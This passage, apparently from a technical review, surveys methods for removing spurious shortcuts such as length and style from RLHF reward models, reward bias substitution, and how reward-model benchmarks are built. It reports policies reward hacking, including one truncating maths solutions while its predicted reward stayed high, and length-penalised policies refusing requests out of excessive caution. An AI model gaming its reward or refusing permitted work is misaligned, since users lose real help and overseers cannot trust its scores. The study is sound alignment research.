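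The experiments are more encouraging than this argument suggests. In one test, Yang and colleagues planted a shortcut by putting the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses in the training data. They then tested the reward models on pairs where 30% of all responses began with the phrase. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered accuracy by 11.4 percentage points for an ordinary reward model, but by only 1.7 points for CausalRM. The researchers describe this as a test of sycophancy, although the phrase has nothing to do with the user's opinion.

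Another test replaced the final answer in correct maths solutions with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model. Its average score also varied less with solution length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between length groups, against 0.12 for ODIN. Training took 6.5 hours instead of 6.2. The adversary and the KL penalties that limit information both seem to matter. Removing the adversary lowered accuracy on unfamiliar maths benchmarks by 4.1 points, and removing the KL penalties lowered it by 11.0.

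*DynaCF* keeps the ordinary network and changes how much each pair counts. In this method, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use rules to make cosmetic edits to each preferred response, such as removing headings, repeated sentences and confident stock phrases. As training proceeds, the current reward model scores the original and edited versions. If m is the preferred response's lead over the rejected one and m′ₖ its lead after edit k, the pair's sensitivity and weight are

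s = average of |m − m′ₖ| + μ · (share of edits for which m′ₖ < 0)

w = max(0.1, 1 − s).

Suppose the lead is 1.2 points and two edits reduce it to 0.9 and 0.5. The average change is 0.5, neither edit reverses the order, and the pair counts half as much as usual.

These weights weaken a shortcut without removing it. In the worked example, the score depends only on length. DynaCF edits the preferred response only when it is the longer one, shortening it to the length of the other. If length is worth b points, pairs won by the longer answer have weight 1 − b and the others have weight 1. The best-fitting value then satisfies b = ln[0.9(1 − b)/0.1], which gives about 0.76 points, compared with 2.20 without the weights. The bonus doesn't fall to zero because, as it shrinks, the score becomes less sensitive to the edit and the pairs that support the bonus regain some of their weight.

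On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, DynaCF raised accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0% for a reward model built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 49.8% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion parameters. The larger model's score on RewardBench 2 hardly changed, rising from 67.9% to 68.0%. Scoring the edited responses increased training compute by 12% to 13%.

The result depends on when the weights are computed. When Liu and colleagues computed them once, before training, the smaller model's overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, below the 69.0% of ordinary training. An untrained reward model has not yet learned shortcuts, so the way the edits change its scores is a poor predictor of which pairs will cause problems. Using the edited responses as extra training pairs also lowered accuracy slightly, so counterfactual pairs don't always help, though these were rule-based edits of the preferred response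 and not the rewrites used in Crome.

DynaCF finds sensitive pairs during training, but people still choose which edits to try. It can't detect reliance on a feature that none of those edits changes, and it doesn't edit rejected responses.

### Correcting a finished reward model

Retraining isn't always possible, for instance when a developer uses someone else's reward model. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how the score changes with length and subtracts the trend:

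r_cal(x, y) = r(x, y) − b(length of y).

The method estimates b at a given length by regressing score on length, giving the most weight to responses of similar length. Unlike a single straight line, this local regression can capture a reward model that favours extra words in short answers and penalises them in long ones. The method needs scored responses but no new labels.

The correction treats the whole trend of score with length as bias. Suppose answers of 100 words score 3 on average and answers of 300 words score 5. Calibration removes the two-point difference, so if the longer answers were really one point better on average, it now undervalues them by one point. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that balancing for length can penalise answers that need to be long. A full proof needs more words than an answer to a yes-or-no question, so one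 correction for all prompts can be too weak for some and too strong for others. The same objection applies to ODIN and to PRISM's correlation penalty, because both rely on averages over many prompts.

Fein and colleagues intervene inside the network instead of adjusting the score. Let h be the list of activations from which the reward model computes its score, and let v be a direction of length 1 along which h moves when a response gains the unwanted feature. One can estimate such a direction from pairs of responses that differ in that feature. The projection

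h′ = h − (v · h)v

removes whatever part of h lies along v and leaves the rest unchanged. If the last layer computes r = w · h, the new score is

r′ = r − (w · v)(v · h),

so movement along v no longer affects it.

This works well when the unwanted feature's direction overlaps little with those of other features. Suppose that padding moves h by (1, 0), correctness moves it by (0, 1), and w = (1, 2). Padding then adds 1 point to the reward and correctness adds 2. The projection removes padding's point and leaves correctness's contribution unchanged. If correctness instead moves h by (0.6, 0.8), the projection reduces its contribution from 2.2 points to 1.6, because it also removes the part that correctness shares with padding.

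The projection used by Fein and colleagues worked for length, hedging and answer position, but not for sycophancy or a preference for a particular model's style. Padding an answer, adding a hedging sentence or moving an option doesn't change which answer is correct, so the contrasting pairs isolate each feature. Agreement can't be separated from correctness in the same way, so the projection also reduced agreement with users who were right. A language model's style consists of many small habits of wording, some of which may correlate with better answers, so a single direction is unlikely to capture it cleanly.

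### Averaging over several reward models

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models, usually trained on the same pairs from different random starting points. The reward can be the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two options make it harder for a policy to exploit one model's mistake. In *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), as in the PPO experiments described earlier, ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members can make the same errors.

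A shortcut in the training pairs is one such shared error. If every reward model in the ensemble learns to add 2.20 points for length, the average and the lowest score both include those points, and a penalty for disagreement doesn't remove them.

Averaging can even strengthen a shared shortcut. In the earlier best-of-16 example, the reward model returned quality plus length, Q + L. Suppose each ensemble member also adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the average gain from best-of-16, in standard deviations.

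| Reward models averaged | Gain in quality | Gain in length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Unlimited | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Perfect reward model | 1.77 | 0 |

Averaging removes the independent errors, so the chosen answer is better but also longer. Adding more members can't raise the gain in quality above 1.25.

Ensemble members with different base models or training data should share fewer errors. This diversity would help with the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom", where Gemma and Llama reward models lean in opposite directions. It would help less with hedging, since all five models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised it. An ensemble of five also needs roughly five times as much computing power as a single model to score each response.

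### What the methods need to know

The table compares the methods by what developers must specify, what each method assumes about quality, and how researchers have tested it on a policy's output.

| Method | What developers specify | Main assumption | Policy test |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | No shortcut | Features independent of the prompt don't affect quality | Best-of-n and DPO |
| ODIN | Length | Quality is uncorrelated with length | DPO |
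| PRISM | Each feature to suppress | Quality is uncorrelated with those features | Best-of-n and DPO |
| CausalRM | No shortcut | The network can separate causal from spurious information | PPO |
| DynaCF | Rules for cosmetic edits | The edits leave quality unchanged | None |
| Ensembles | No shortcut | Reward models make different errors | PPO |

Calibration and projection also need a named feature. Calibration assumes that the trend in scores with that feature is entirely bias, and projection assumes that the feature has its own direction. Methods that don't need a named feature still make assumptions about which features matter, and these are harder to check because nobody has written down what the method will remove.

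The published scores don't give a reliable ranking of these methods. The experiments use different base models and data, and each method's developers ran the competing methods themselves. Ye and colleagues report higher win rates for PRISM's policies than for those of RRM and ODIN, and Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy for CausalRM than for ODIN. The order can also depend on the test. In the RRM experiments, ODIN's policy did worse than RRM's on AlpacaEval 2 but slightly better on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, where it scored 8.39 and RRM's scored 8.31.

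Tests on fixed pairs can also miss a serious failure. In maths experiments, Yang and colleagues compared CausalRM with InfoRM, an earlier method that limits the information in a single list of numbers. InfoRM ranked 66.1% of pairs correctly on familiar benchmarks, slightly below an ordinary reward model (67.9%) and CausalRM (70.1%). The policy solved 66.9% of problems before PPO. After PPO, it solved 67.8% when trained with the ordinary reward model, 74.0% with CausalRM and 48.0% with InfoRM. During training, the InfoRM policy increasingly cut its solutions short and left out the final answer in the required format, while its predicted reward stayed high.

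## How removing one bias can strengthen another

Removing a reward model's preference for length can still make the policy worse. A response's features are correlated, so rewarding one also changes the others, and removing that reward changes them again. Lamparth and colleagues call it reward bias substitution when a correction changes another spurious feature in the policy's answers and the true reward does not improve.

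Suppose that length and confidence are normally distributed across the reference policy's answers to a prompt. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is −0.5, so longer answers tend to be less confident. The reward model returns 0.8 × length + 0.5 × confidence, and β is 1. With normally distributed features and a reward that adds them up with weights wₖ, the optimal policy shifts the average of feature φⱼ by

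(1/β) · Σₖ wₖ · Cov(φⱼ, φₖ).

Confidence therefore rises by 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, and length by 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.55. If a developer removes the weight on length, confidence rises by 0.5 instead of 0.1, and length falls by 0.25. The reward model's weight on confidence is the same in both cases, but in the first case the reward for length cancels most of its effect.

The correlation of −0.5 is invented, but a negative correlation is plausible. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they hedge and elaborate more. A penalty on length could also favour flattery. In 14,375 answers by eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault, the answers that endorsed the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after adjusting for model and prompt. However, there was no reliable link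 between length and the models' separate yes-or-no verdicts on the same posts.

### Why the correction passes its own test

With the features collected in a vector Φ and E denoting the average over the test distribution, the linear-reliance coefficients defined earlier are

g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ · E[Φr].

A single-axis correction is any change to the reward model that brings one coefficient, gᵢ, closer to zero. The standard version subtracts that feature's contribution:

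r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − gᵢ · φᵢ(x, y).

Subtracting gᵢφᵢ from the score subtracts gᵢ from the coefficient of φᵢ, so repeating the regression on the same test responses gives a coefficient of exactly zero for φᵢ and leaves the other coefficients unchanged. In the example, the test would show reliance on length falling from 0.8 to 0 and reliance on confidence staying at 0.5, even though the policy's shift in confidence is about to grow fivefold.

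Real reward models aren't linear, so the correction depends on which test responses developers use to fit it. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward that contained both length and length squared. When fitted to test responses of average length, the correction subtracted 1.0 points per standard deviation of length, and the optimised policy's true reward fell by 0.10. When fitted to test responses that were 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, where the score mostly falls as length increases, the correction added 1.4 points per standard deviation, and the true reward rose by 0.14. The reward model and reference policy were the same in both cases.

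### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy optimised for the original reward with the policy optimised for the corrected one. They look at the change in average true reward, ΔJ, and the drift Δⱼ in the average of each spurious feature other than the one the correction targets.

Adding a quality feature to the example produces all the outcomes. Suppose the true reward is quality alone, and the reward model returns 0.8 × length + 0.5 × confidence + quality, with quality and confidence uncorrelated. Removing the weight on length then changes confidence and quality each by −0.8 times that feature's correlation with length.

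| Outcome | Length–confidence correlation | Length–quality correlation | Drift in confidence | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful mitigation | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.24 |
| Contaminated success | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Neutral substitution | −0.5 | 0 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Harmful substitution | −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.40 | −0.24 |
| Overcorrection | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.24 |
| No effect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

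Overcorrection can mean that the correction was too large or that the feature carried useful information. Developers can tell which by applying only a fraction of the correction. If some fraction gives a higher true reward than the uncorrected reward model, the full correction was too strong. In the overcorrection row above, no fraction helps, because applying half the correction still does half as much damage as applying all of it.

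The taxonomy counts a drift in either direction as substitution if the true reward doesn't improve, so the label alone doesn't show that another bias has grown. If length and confidence had a correlation of +0.5, removing the weight on length would reduce the shift in confidence from 0.9 to 0.5. The second bias would weaken, but the outcome could still count as substitution. The second bias also weakens in the example of substitution in Lamparth and colleagues' main proof, although the proof works just as well with a negative correlation.

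### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues tested for substitution by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO. The reward came from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models in the earlier bias tests, minus a penalty on length:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · (number of tokens)/100.

The experiment used penalty strengths λ of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each, and every policy was trained for 600 steps on UltraFeedback prompts. After training, the policies answered 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and stated how likely each answer was to be correct. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 compared these answers with the known ones. The policies also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

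| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Confidence as a guide to correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The fourth measure is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so chance is 0.5. At λ = 8, confidence rose, while accuracy on TriviaQA and the link between confidence and correctness both fell by statistically significant amounts. Training without a penalty left all three close to their starting values, so the penalty caused the changes. Sycophancy, measured by how often a policy abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it, did not change significantly.

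The evidence is weaker for a moderate penalty. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as before training, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were borderline significant at most. The clear harm came at λ = 8, which made answers shorter than the original model's. That penalty may have been too strong, because the researchers chose the penalty strengths in advance instead of matching them to the reward model's measured reliance on length.

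The experiment also doesn't show that optimising for confidence caused the wrong answers. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The researchers classify the result as harmful substitution because a spurious feature drifted and the true reward, approximated by TriviaQA accuracy, fell. They didn't test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence among the penalised policy's answers. They also didn't measure whether that policy declined to answer more often, though they think this unlikely.

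An earlier experiment applied a length penalty of the same form to three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The penalised policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the policies began to refuse requests out of excessive caution. The study gave examples of these refusals but did not measure how often policies trained without the penalty refused.

### Published length corrections under best-of-n

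Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two length corrections from the previous section, the local regression that Huang and colleagues use for calibration and the projection of Fein and colleagues. Three researchers worked on both the projection and the re-test, so the comparison was not independent. For each prompt, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model generated 64 answers, and each of the five reward models selected one, with and without a correction.

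Across pooled answers to different AlpacaEval prompts, the average absolute correlation between length and score for the five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037 after calibration. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones best-of-n compares, it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the correlations within prompts and how often, after adjusting for length, a judge preferred the answer chosen with calibration to the one chosen without it.

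| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Calibrated | Projected | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

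The pooled trend mixes differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose scores rise by 1 point per 100 words across all answers, mostly because prompts that need long answers happen to get high scores, but by only 0.2 points per 100 words among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the pooled trend then penalizes the longer of two answers to the same prompt by 0.8 points per 100 extra words. Developers can avoid this by measuring each score and each feature relative to its average for the prompt.

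Calibration significantly lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two, though never by more than two percentage points. On GSM8K, it reduced the accuracy of the answers chosen by AllenAI's model from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed the other models' accuracy by less than one point. The projection did better overall, but it also brought the correlation for AllenAI's model almost to zero and gave that model the lowest win rate in the table. Even a correction that works within prompts can therefore make the chosen answers worse.

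These tests show that a correction can look successful on pooled data but fail when used to select answers. Because they measured only length, they can't distinguish substitution from overcorrection.

### What the two theorems prove

The impossibility theorem concerns benchmarks that score a correction on fixed test responses. It has three premises:

1. The benchmark may use the original score, the corrected score, the listed features and even the true reward, but only as they occur together on the test distribution.
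2. The test distribution, the correction, β, the features and all the rewards stay fixed, while the reference policy varies.
3. The reference policy's responses may be distributed differently from the test responses.

Under these premises, there are four reference policies for which every such benchmark gives identical results. Yet the correction has a different outcome with each policy: successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection.

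The rows in the table of outcomes differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in the reference policy's answers. If these three features are uncorrelated on the test distribution in every case, the benchmark data is the same for every row, and it is impossible to tell from that data which row applies. Adding test pairs or measuring more features on them doesn't help.

This proof shows only that such cases exist, not how common they are. It also depends on the third premise. If the test responses come from the reference policy and β is known, an evaluator can weight each response by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimised policy would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

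The sufficiency theorem states what would be enough to classify a correction:

1. The original and corrected scores, the true reward and the features are bounded on the reference policy's responses and have finite variance on the test distribution.
2. No listed feature is an exact linear combination of the others on the test distribution.
3. Each feature can vary while the others stay fixed.
4. The evaluator knows which features are spurious, and knows the average true reward and average features of the policies optimised before and after the correction.

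The evaluator can then calculate ΔJ and every Δⱼ and determine the outcome from them. This is true almost by definition, since these quantities define the outcomes. The difficulty is in the fourth premise, because the true reward is usually unobservable. Any practical test therefore needs a substitute, such as TriviaQA accuracy or a judge that doesn't share the reward model's biases.

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning, and none met it. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the best-of-n re-test. Another 12 reported a better policy but didn't report changes across a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining 13 didn't measure the change in true reward on the policy's outputs. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, the feature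 that changed in the GRPO experiment. This doesn't mean that the methods failed, because an improvement in true reward is useful evidence even if a developer hasn't checked for side effects.

One recommended test is to optimise against the corrected reward model, with best-of-n or a short training run, from at least two reference policies. Developers should then report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, as well as the spread of the scores before and after the correction. The spread matters because halving all score differences has the same effect as doubling β, even though every ranking stays the same.

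### How much depends on the assumptions

The choice of features matters most, because a clean result means only that no listed feature drifted. Checking only length, confidence and sycophancy would have missed the excessive refusals in the earlier length-penalty experiment. But a longer list makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent features, each tested at a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Lamparth and colleagues do not adjust for this because they would rather raise false alarms than miss a substitution.

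The result also depends on how each feature is classified. The paper's definition tends to class length as relevant, so a correction for sycophancy that made answers longer would not count as substitution. The taxonomy also uses only averages, so a policy that became overconfident on hard questions and equally underconfident on easy ones would show no drift.

The regularity assumptions are less of a concern. A language model with a limit on response length has finitely many possible responses, so their scores are bounded. The normal distributions in the examples are not bounded, but the researchers show that their conclusions still hold when the extreme values are cut off. The premise that features can vary separately is more fragile, since it fails for agreement and correctness on a yes-or-no question, as described earlier.

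The theorems apply to models of any size, but the experiments give little idea of how large the effect would be in a leading chatbot. The GRPO result comes from one 3-billion-parameter policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. Training also capped answers at 256 tokens, which limited how long the unpenalised policy's answers could become. As of early October 2026, the paper appears to have no published reply or independent replication.

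## How reward-model benchmarks are built

A benchmark for reward models has four parts: prompts, two or more responses to each prompt, a basis for judging one response better, and a rule that turns the reward model's scores into a result. Each part can hide or expose a shortcut. For example, if the better response is always longer, a reward model that only counts words gets a perfect score under any scoring rule.

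### Held-out preference pairs

The simplest test is to hold out some preference pairs from training and measure how often the reward model ranks them correctly. These pairs come from the same labellers and language models as the training data, so they contain the same spurious correlations. This is why the length rule in the earlier worked example could score 90%.

Labelling errors also limit this test. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. If each contractor picks the better response with the same probability q on every pair, and their errors are independent, then q² + (1 − q)² = 0.726, which gives q ≈ 0.84. A perfect reward model would therefore match only about 84% of the held-out labels. A model could score higher only if the errors followed a pattern, such as a preference for confident answers, and it had learned that pattern.

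### RewardBench and its artefacts

The first widely used benchmark was *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) announced in March 2024 along with a leaderboard. It contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response, in four categories: chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning. The benchmark measures how often a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one, so random guessing would be right half the time.

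Some of the difficult pairs test whether a reward model judges responses only by how well written they look. The rejected responses in these pairs look well written but answer a different prompt, as Pyatkin, Miranda and colleagues explained when they announced *RewardBench*. A reward model that relies on this shortcut will often get these pairs wrong.

Other pairs can be ranked correctly using a shortcut. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) object that benchmark developers often save money by taking the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weaker model. A reward model can then rank the pair by recognising the strong model's style. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) found a cruder artefact in RewardBench's maths pairs. Every chosen solution put its final answer in a LaTeX box, and every rejected solution put it under the heading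 "Answer". When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell from above 95% to as low as 73%. That is still well above chance, so the reward models had learned more than the format, but the original pairs couldn't be used to measure how much more.

### Crossing correctness with style

Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to separate correctness from style. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most pairs, so a reward model couldn't score well by recognising which response came from a stronger model. For factual questions, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to insert errors into a correct answer, and people checked the results. For maths and code, the researchers sampled several answers and used known solutions or software tests to find a correct one and a wrong one. The safety pairs contrast a helpful answer with a needless refusal, or a refusal with a harmful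 answer from an uncensored model.

GPT-4o then produced three versions of each response: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Comparing each version of the correct response with each version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

The figures below are invented to show how the scoring works. They describe a reward model that adds 0.8 points for correctness, 1 point for detail and a further 0.5 for Markdown, with enough noise that the correct response wins with probability σ(its average lead).

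| Correct response | Against concise wrong response | Against detailed | Against detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 69% | 45% | 33% |
| Detailed | 86% | 69% | 57% |
| Detailed with Markdown | 91% | 79% | 69% |

Easy accuracy, 85% in this example, is the average of the three cells below the diagonal, where the correct response has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy, 69%, is the average of the cells on the diagonal, where the styles match. Hard accuracy, 45%, is the average of the three cells above the diagonal, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style.

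The average of all nine cells is 66%. A reward model that detected errors equally well but had no style preference would score 69% in every cell. The preference lowers the average by only three points because the gains below the diagonal offset most of the losses above it. The preference is much clearer in the 40-point gap between easy and hard accuracy.

A high score on hard comparisons doesn't by itself show that a reward model ignores style. If the model in the example subtracted the points it gives for detail and Markdown, its accuracy would be 85% on hard comparisons and 45% on easy ones. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, one of nearly 40 models that Liu and colleagues tested, scored 57.5% on easy comparisons and 69.4% on hard ones, which suggests that it favoured plainer answers. Newer reward models that penalise padding could gain on hard comparisons in the same way.

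Most models had the opposite bias. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average in 2024, at 70.1%. It scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. On hard comparisons, it scored only 28.4% in maths and 30.7% in code. Another reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement". It gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

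The style control is imperfect. In the chat pairs, detailed correct responses average 351 tokens and detailed wrong ones average 406, so a reward model that penalises length has a slight advantage even in the normal comparisons.

Two models can rank in a different order on RewardBench than on RM-Bench. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on both. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored highest on RewardBench, at 93.8%, but only 67.3% on RM-Bench. The researchers' own 8-billion-parameter generative reward model scored 87.2% on RewardBench and had the highest RM-Bench score, 75.7%.

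Liu and colleagues also tested whether hard accuracy predicts how much a trained policy relies on style. They used four policies, each trained with PPO on a reward model built from a different preference data set. They compared each policy's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, before and after adjusting for length and Markdown. The policies whose reward models had higher hard accuracy in chat relied less on style. Four policies are too few to establish how strong this relationship is, and the link between hard accuracy and performance on other tasks was also uncertain (correlation 0.55, p = 0.07).

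### Rewriting without changing the ranking

RM-Bench tests only length and Markdown. Wu and colleagues looked for unknown weaknesses by applying 28 transformations to RewardBench's pairs. Some preserve the meaning exactly, such as putting the text in quotation marks or adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate ordinary noise through paraphrases, typos, or translation into Spanish and back. The rest target particular subjects, for instance by renaming the variables in a program.

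Quotation marks might reasonably lower a response's score, but they affect the chosen and rejected responses alike, so the benchmark tests only whether their ranking stays the same. For each transformation, it reports the drop in ranking accuracy on the pairs that the transformation changes.

All ten reward models tested lost accuracy, including three generative ones, and some transformations lowered accuracy to below chance. The scalar reward model that ranked highest on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

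A drop in accuracy is not always evidence of a shortcut. One transformation shifts each letter of the prompt 13 places through the alphabet, and a reward model may fail to decode it. Another adds the comment "bad" after each line of correct code and "good" after each line of wrong code, which is closer to an attack than to anything a policy would normally write. Paraphrases are a fairer test, and they lower accuracy less. In an ordinary reward model that Wu and colleagues trained, paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 5.0 percentage points on chat and 4.9 on reasoning, while the other transformations lowered it by 15.9 and 21.9 points on average.

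Wu and colleagues also trained a more consistent reward model. HelpSteer2, their training data, gives each response y a quality rating s, and a language model supplied a paraphrase ỹ. The loss for each response was

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²,

where α, normally set to 10, is the price of scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. On difficult chat, the average drop under all transformations shrank from 16.6 to 8.7 points. Accuracy on the transformed pairs rose from 54.1% to 57.7%, but accuracy on the original pairs fell from 70.6% to 66.4%. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have rejected the new model. Yet when each reward model picked the best of 64 responses or supplied such picks for further training, a language-model judge preferred the new one's results, in up to 59% of comparisons.

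### One right answer among four

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 to be harder than RewardBench and independent of the tests that developers use for policies. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. The responses come from 20 language models and, in some cases, people.

Using answers from a variety of models matters because reward models slightly favor text from their own base model or its relatives. Malik and colleagues measured this by having reward models rank eight language models' answers to 977 prompts. If all the correct answers in a benchmark came from Llama, reward models built on Llama could score higher without judging quality any better.

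In five of RewardBench 2's six domains, the reward model scores one right response and three wrong ones, and succeeds only if the right one gets the highest score. Random guessing therefore succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two responses, which leaves more room to tell reward models apart. The rule also lowers the scores of reward models that are better than chance. If a reward model scores the right response above each wrong one 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it scores the right response above all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench, and part of that difference may come from the scoring rule instead of harder questions.

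The table shows how Malik and colleagues established the right answer in each domain, and the highest score among the 21 leading models they list.

| Domain | Prompts | Ground for the right answer | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o and Claude agree that it is accurate | 87.2% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% |
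| Mathematics | 183 | It matches the most common sampled answer, and people check it | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applies a rubric, and people check the result | 96.9% |
| Focus | 495 | It answers the original prompt, while the others answer altered versions | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | The researchers check lists of right and wrong answers | 90.6% |

Some domains are built to block specific shortcuts. In precise instruction following, all four responses to a prompt come from the same language model. If they came from different models, the response that obeyed the constraint might also be better or worse written, and a reward model could rank it by writing quality. The factuality domain is weaker in this respect because some of its wrong answers come from models instructed to make subtle mistakes, which Malik and colleagues found easier for reward models to spot than natural errors. They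 kept these answers because natural errors alone would have given too few prompts.

The Ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score combines two tests. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the margin between right and wrong answers must exceed the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. Suppose red scores 6, green 3 and brown 2. The reward model passes the first test because both rainbow colours beat brown, but fails the second because red leads green by 3 points while green leads brown by only 1. Training on these scores would strengthen the policy's preference for red over green much more than its preference for green over brown, the wrong answer. At β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of red over green by exp(3), or about 20, but the odds of green over brown by only exp(1),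 or about 2.7.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest in the paper's table, at 84.1%, followed by LMUnit, a language-model judge with 72 billion parameters, at 82.1%. The table includes models from 2025, and newer reward models may have since scored higher than both. Scores on Safety and Focus were already close to the maximum, so these domains can no longer distinguish the leading models well.

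Precise instruction following had the most room for improvement and determined which model ranked first. The Skywork model outscored LMUnit by 11.9 points in this domain, which accounts for almost all of its lead in the average. The domain has only 160 prompts, so a score of 66% has a standard error of nearly 4 points.

### Contamination

Contamination can make a reward model look better, or a benchmark look more useful, than it is. A reward model's score is inflated if its developer trained it on the benchmark's pairs or tuned it to similar ones. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlated more strongly among reward models they had trained than among other developers' models. They suggest that some outside developers may have tuned their models to the first version. Using new prompts prevents contamination only until the benchmark is published. reWordBench's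 transformations help for longer, because a reward model that had memorised the original pairs would gain much less on reworded ones.

Sharing prompts with tests of trained policies overstates a reward-model benchmark's value, because the benchmark may seem to predict how well a policy will do partly because the questions are the same. RM-Bench, for example, takes its maths prompts from MATH, a standard test for language models. Malik and colleagues checked their prompts against 20 widely used evaluations and made sure none overlapped.

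### Long answers and labels from language models

Because checking long answers by hand is expensive, *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) used language models to label responses. The responses average about 3,000 tokens, compared with tens to hundreds in earlier benchmarks. The benchmark's five categories are question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning. A scalar reward model with 3 billion parameters had the highest overall score, 74.9%. On mathematical reasoning, however, the generative model Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 90.2%, compared with 78.7% for the best scalar reward model.

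In a separate test, Huang and colleagues planted a single error at different positions in responses of different lengths. The error's position affected how often both kinds of reward model detected it, but response length mainly affected the generative models.

For every category except reasoning, GPT-4o wrote scoring criteria for each prompt and rated the responses against them. The researchers then grouped one response with three lower-rated ones, and kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that the chosen response was better than all three. For reasoning, they used rule-based checks to grade the solutions, and used pairs of responses instead of sets of four.

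The chosen responses are longer on average in every category, by 44% in question answering and 55% in answers based on documents. Huang and colleagues argue that this need not reflect a bias towards length, because long answers should be detailed and often contain more useful information. That is plausible, but the lengths alone don't show whether the extra text is useful detail or padding. Reporting the score of a rule that always picks the longest response would show how well a reward model could do using only length.

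The labels can also depend on whether a model rates responses against criteria or compares them directly. Ratings from a version of GPT-4o helped produce the labels, but when the same model had to select the best of the four responses directly, it picked the one labelled best only 46.5% of the time in question answering and 56.9% in writing.

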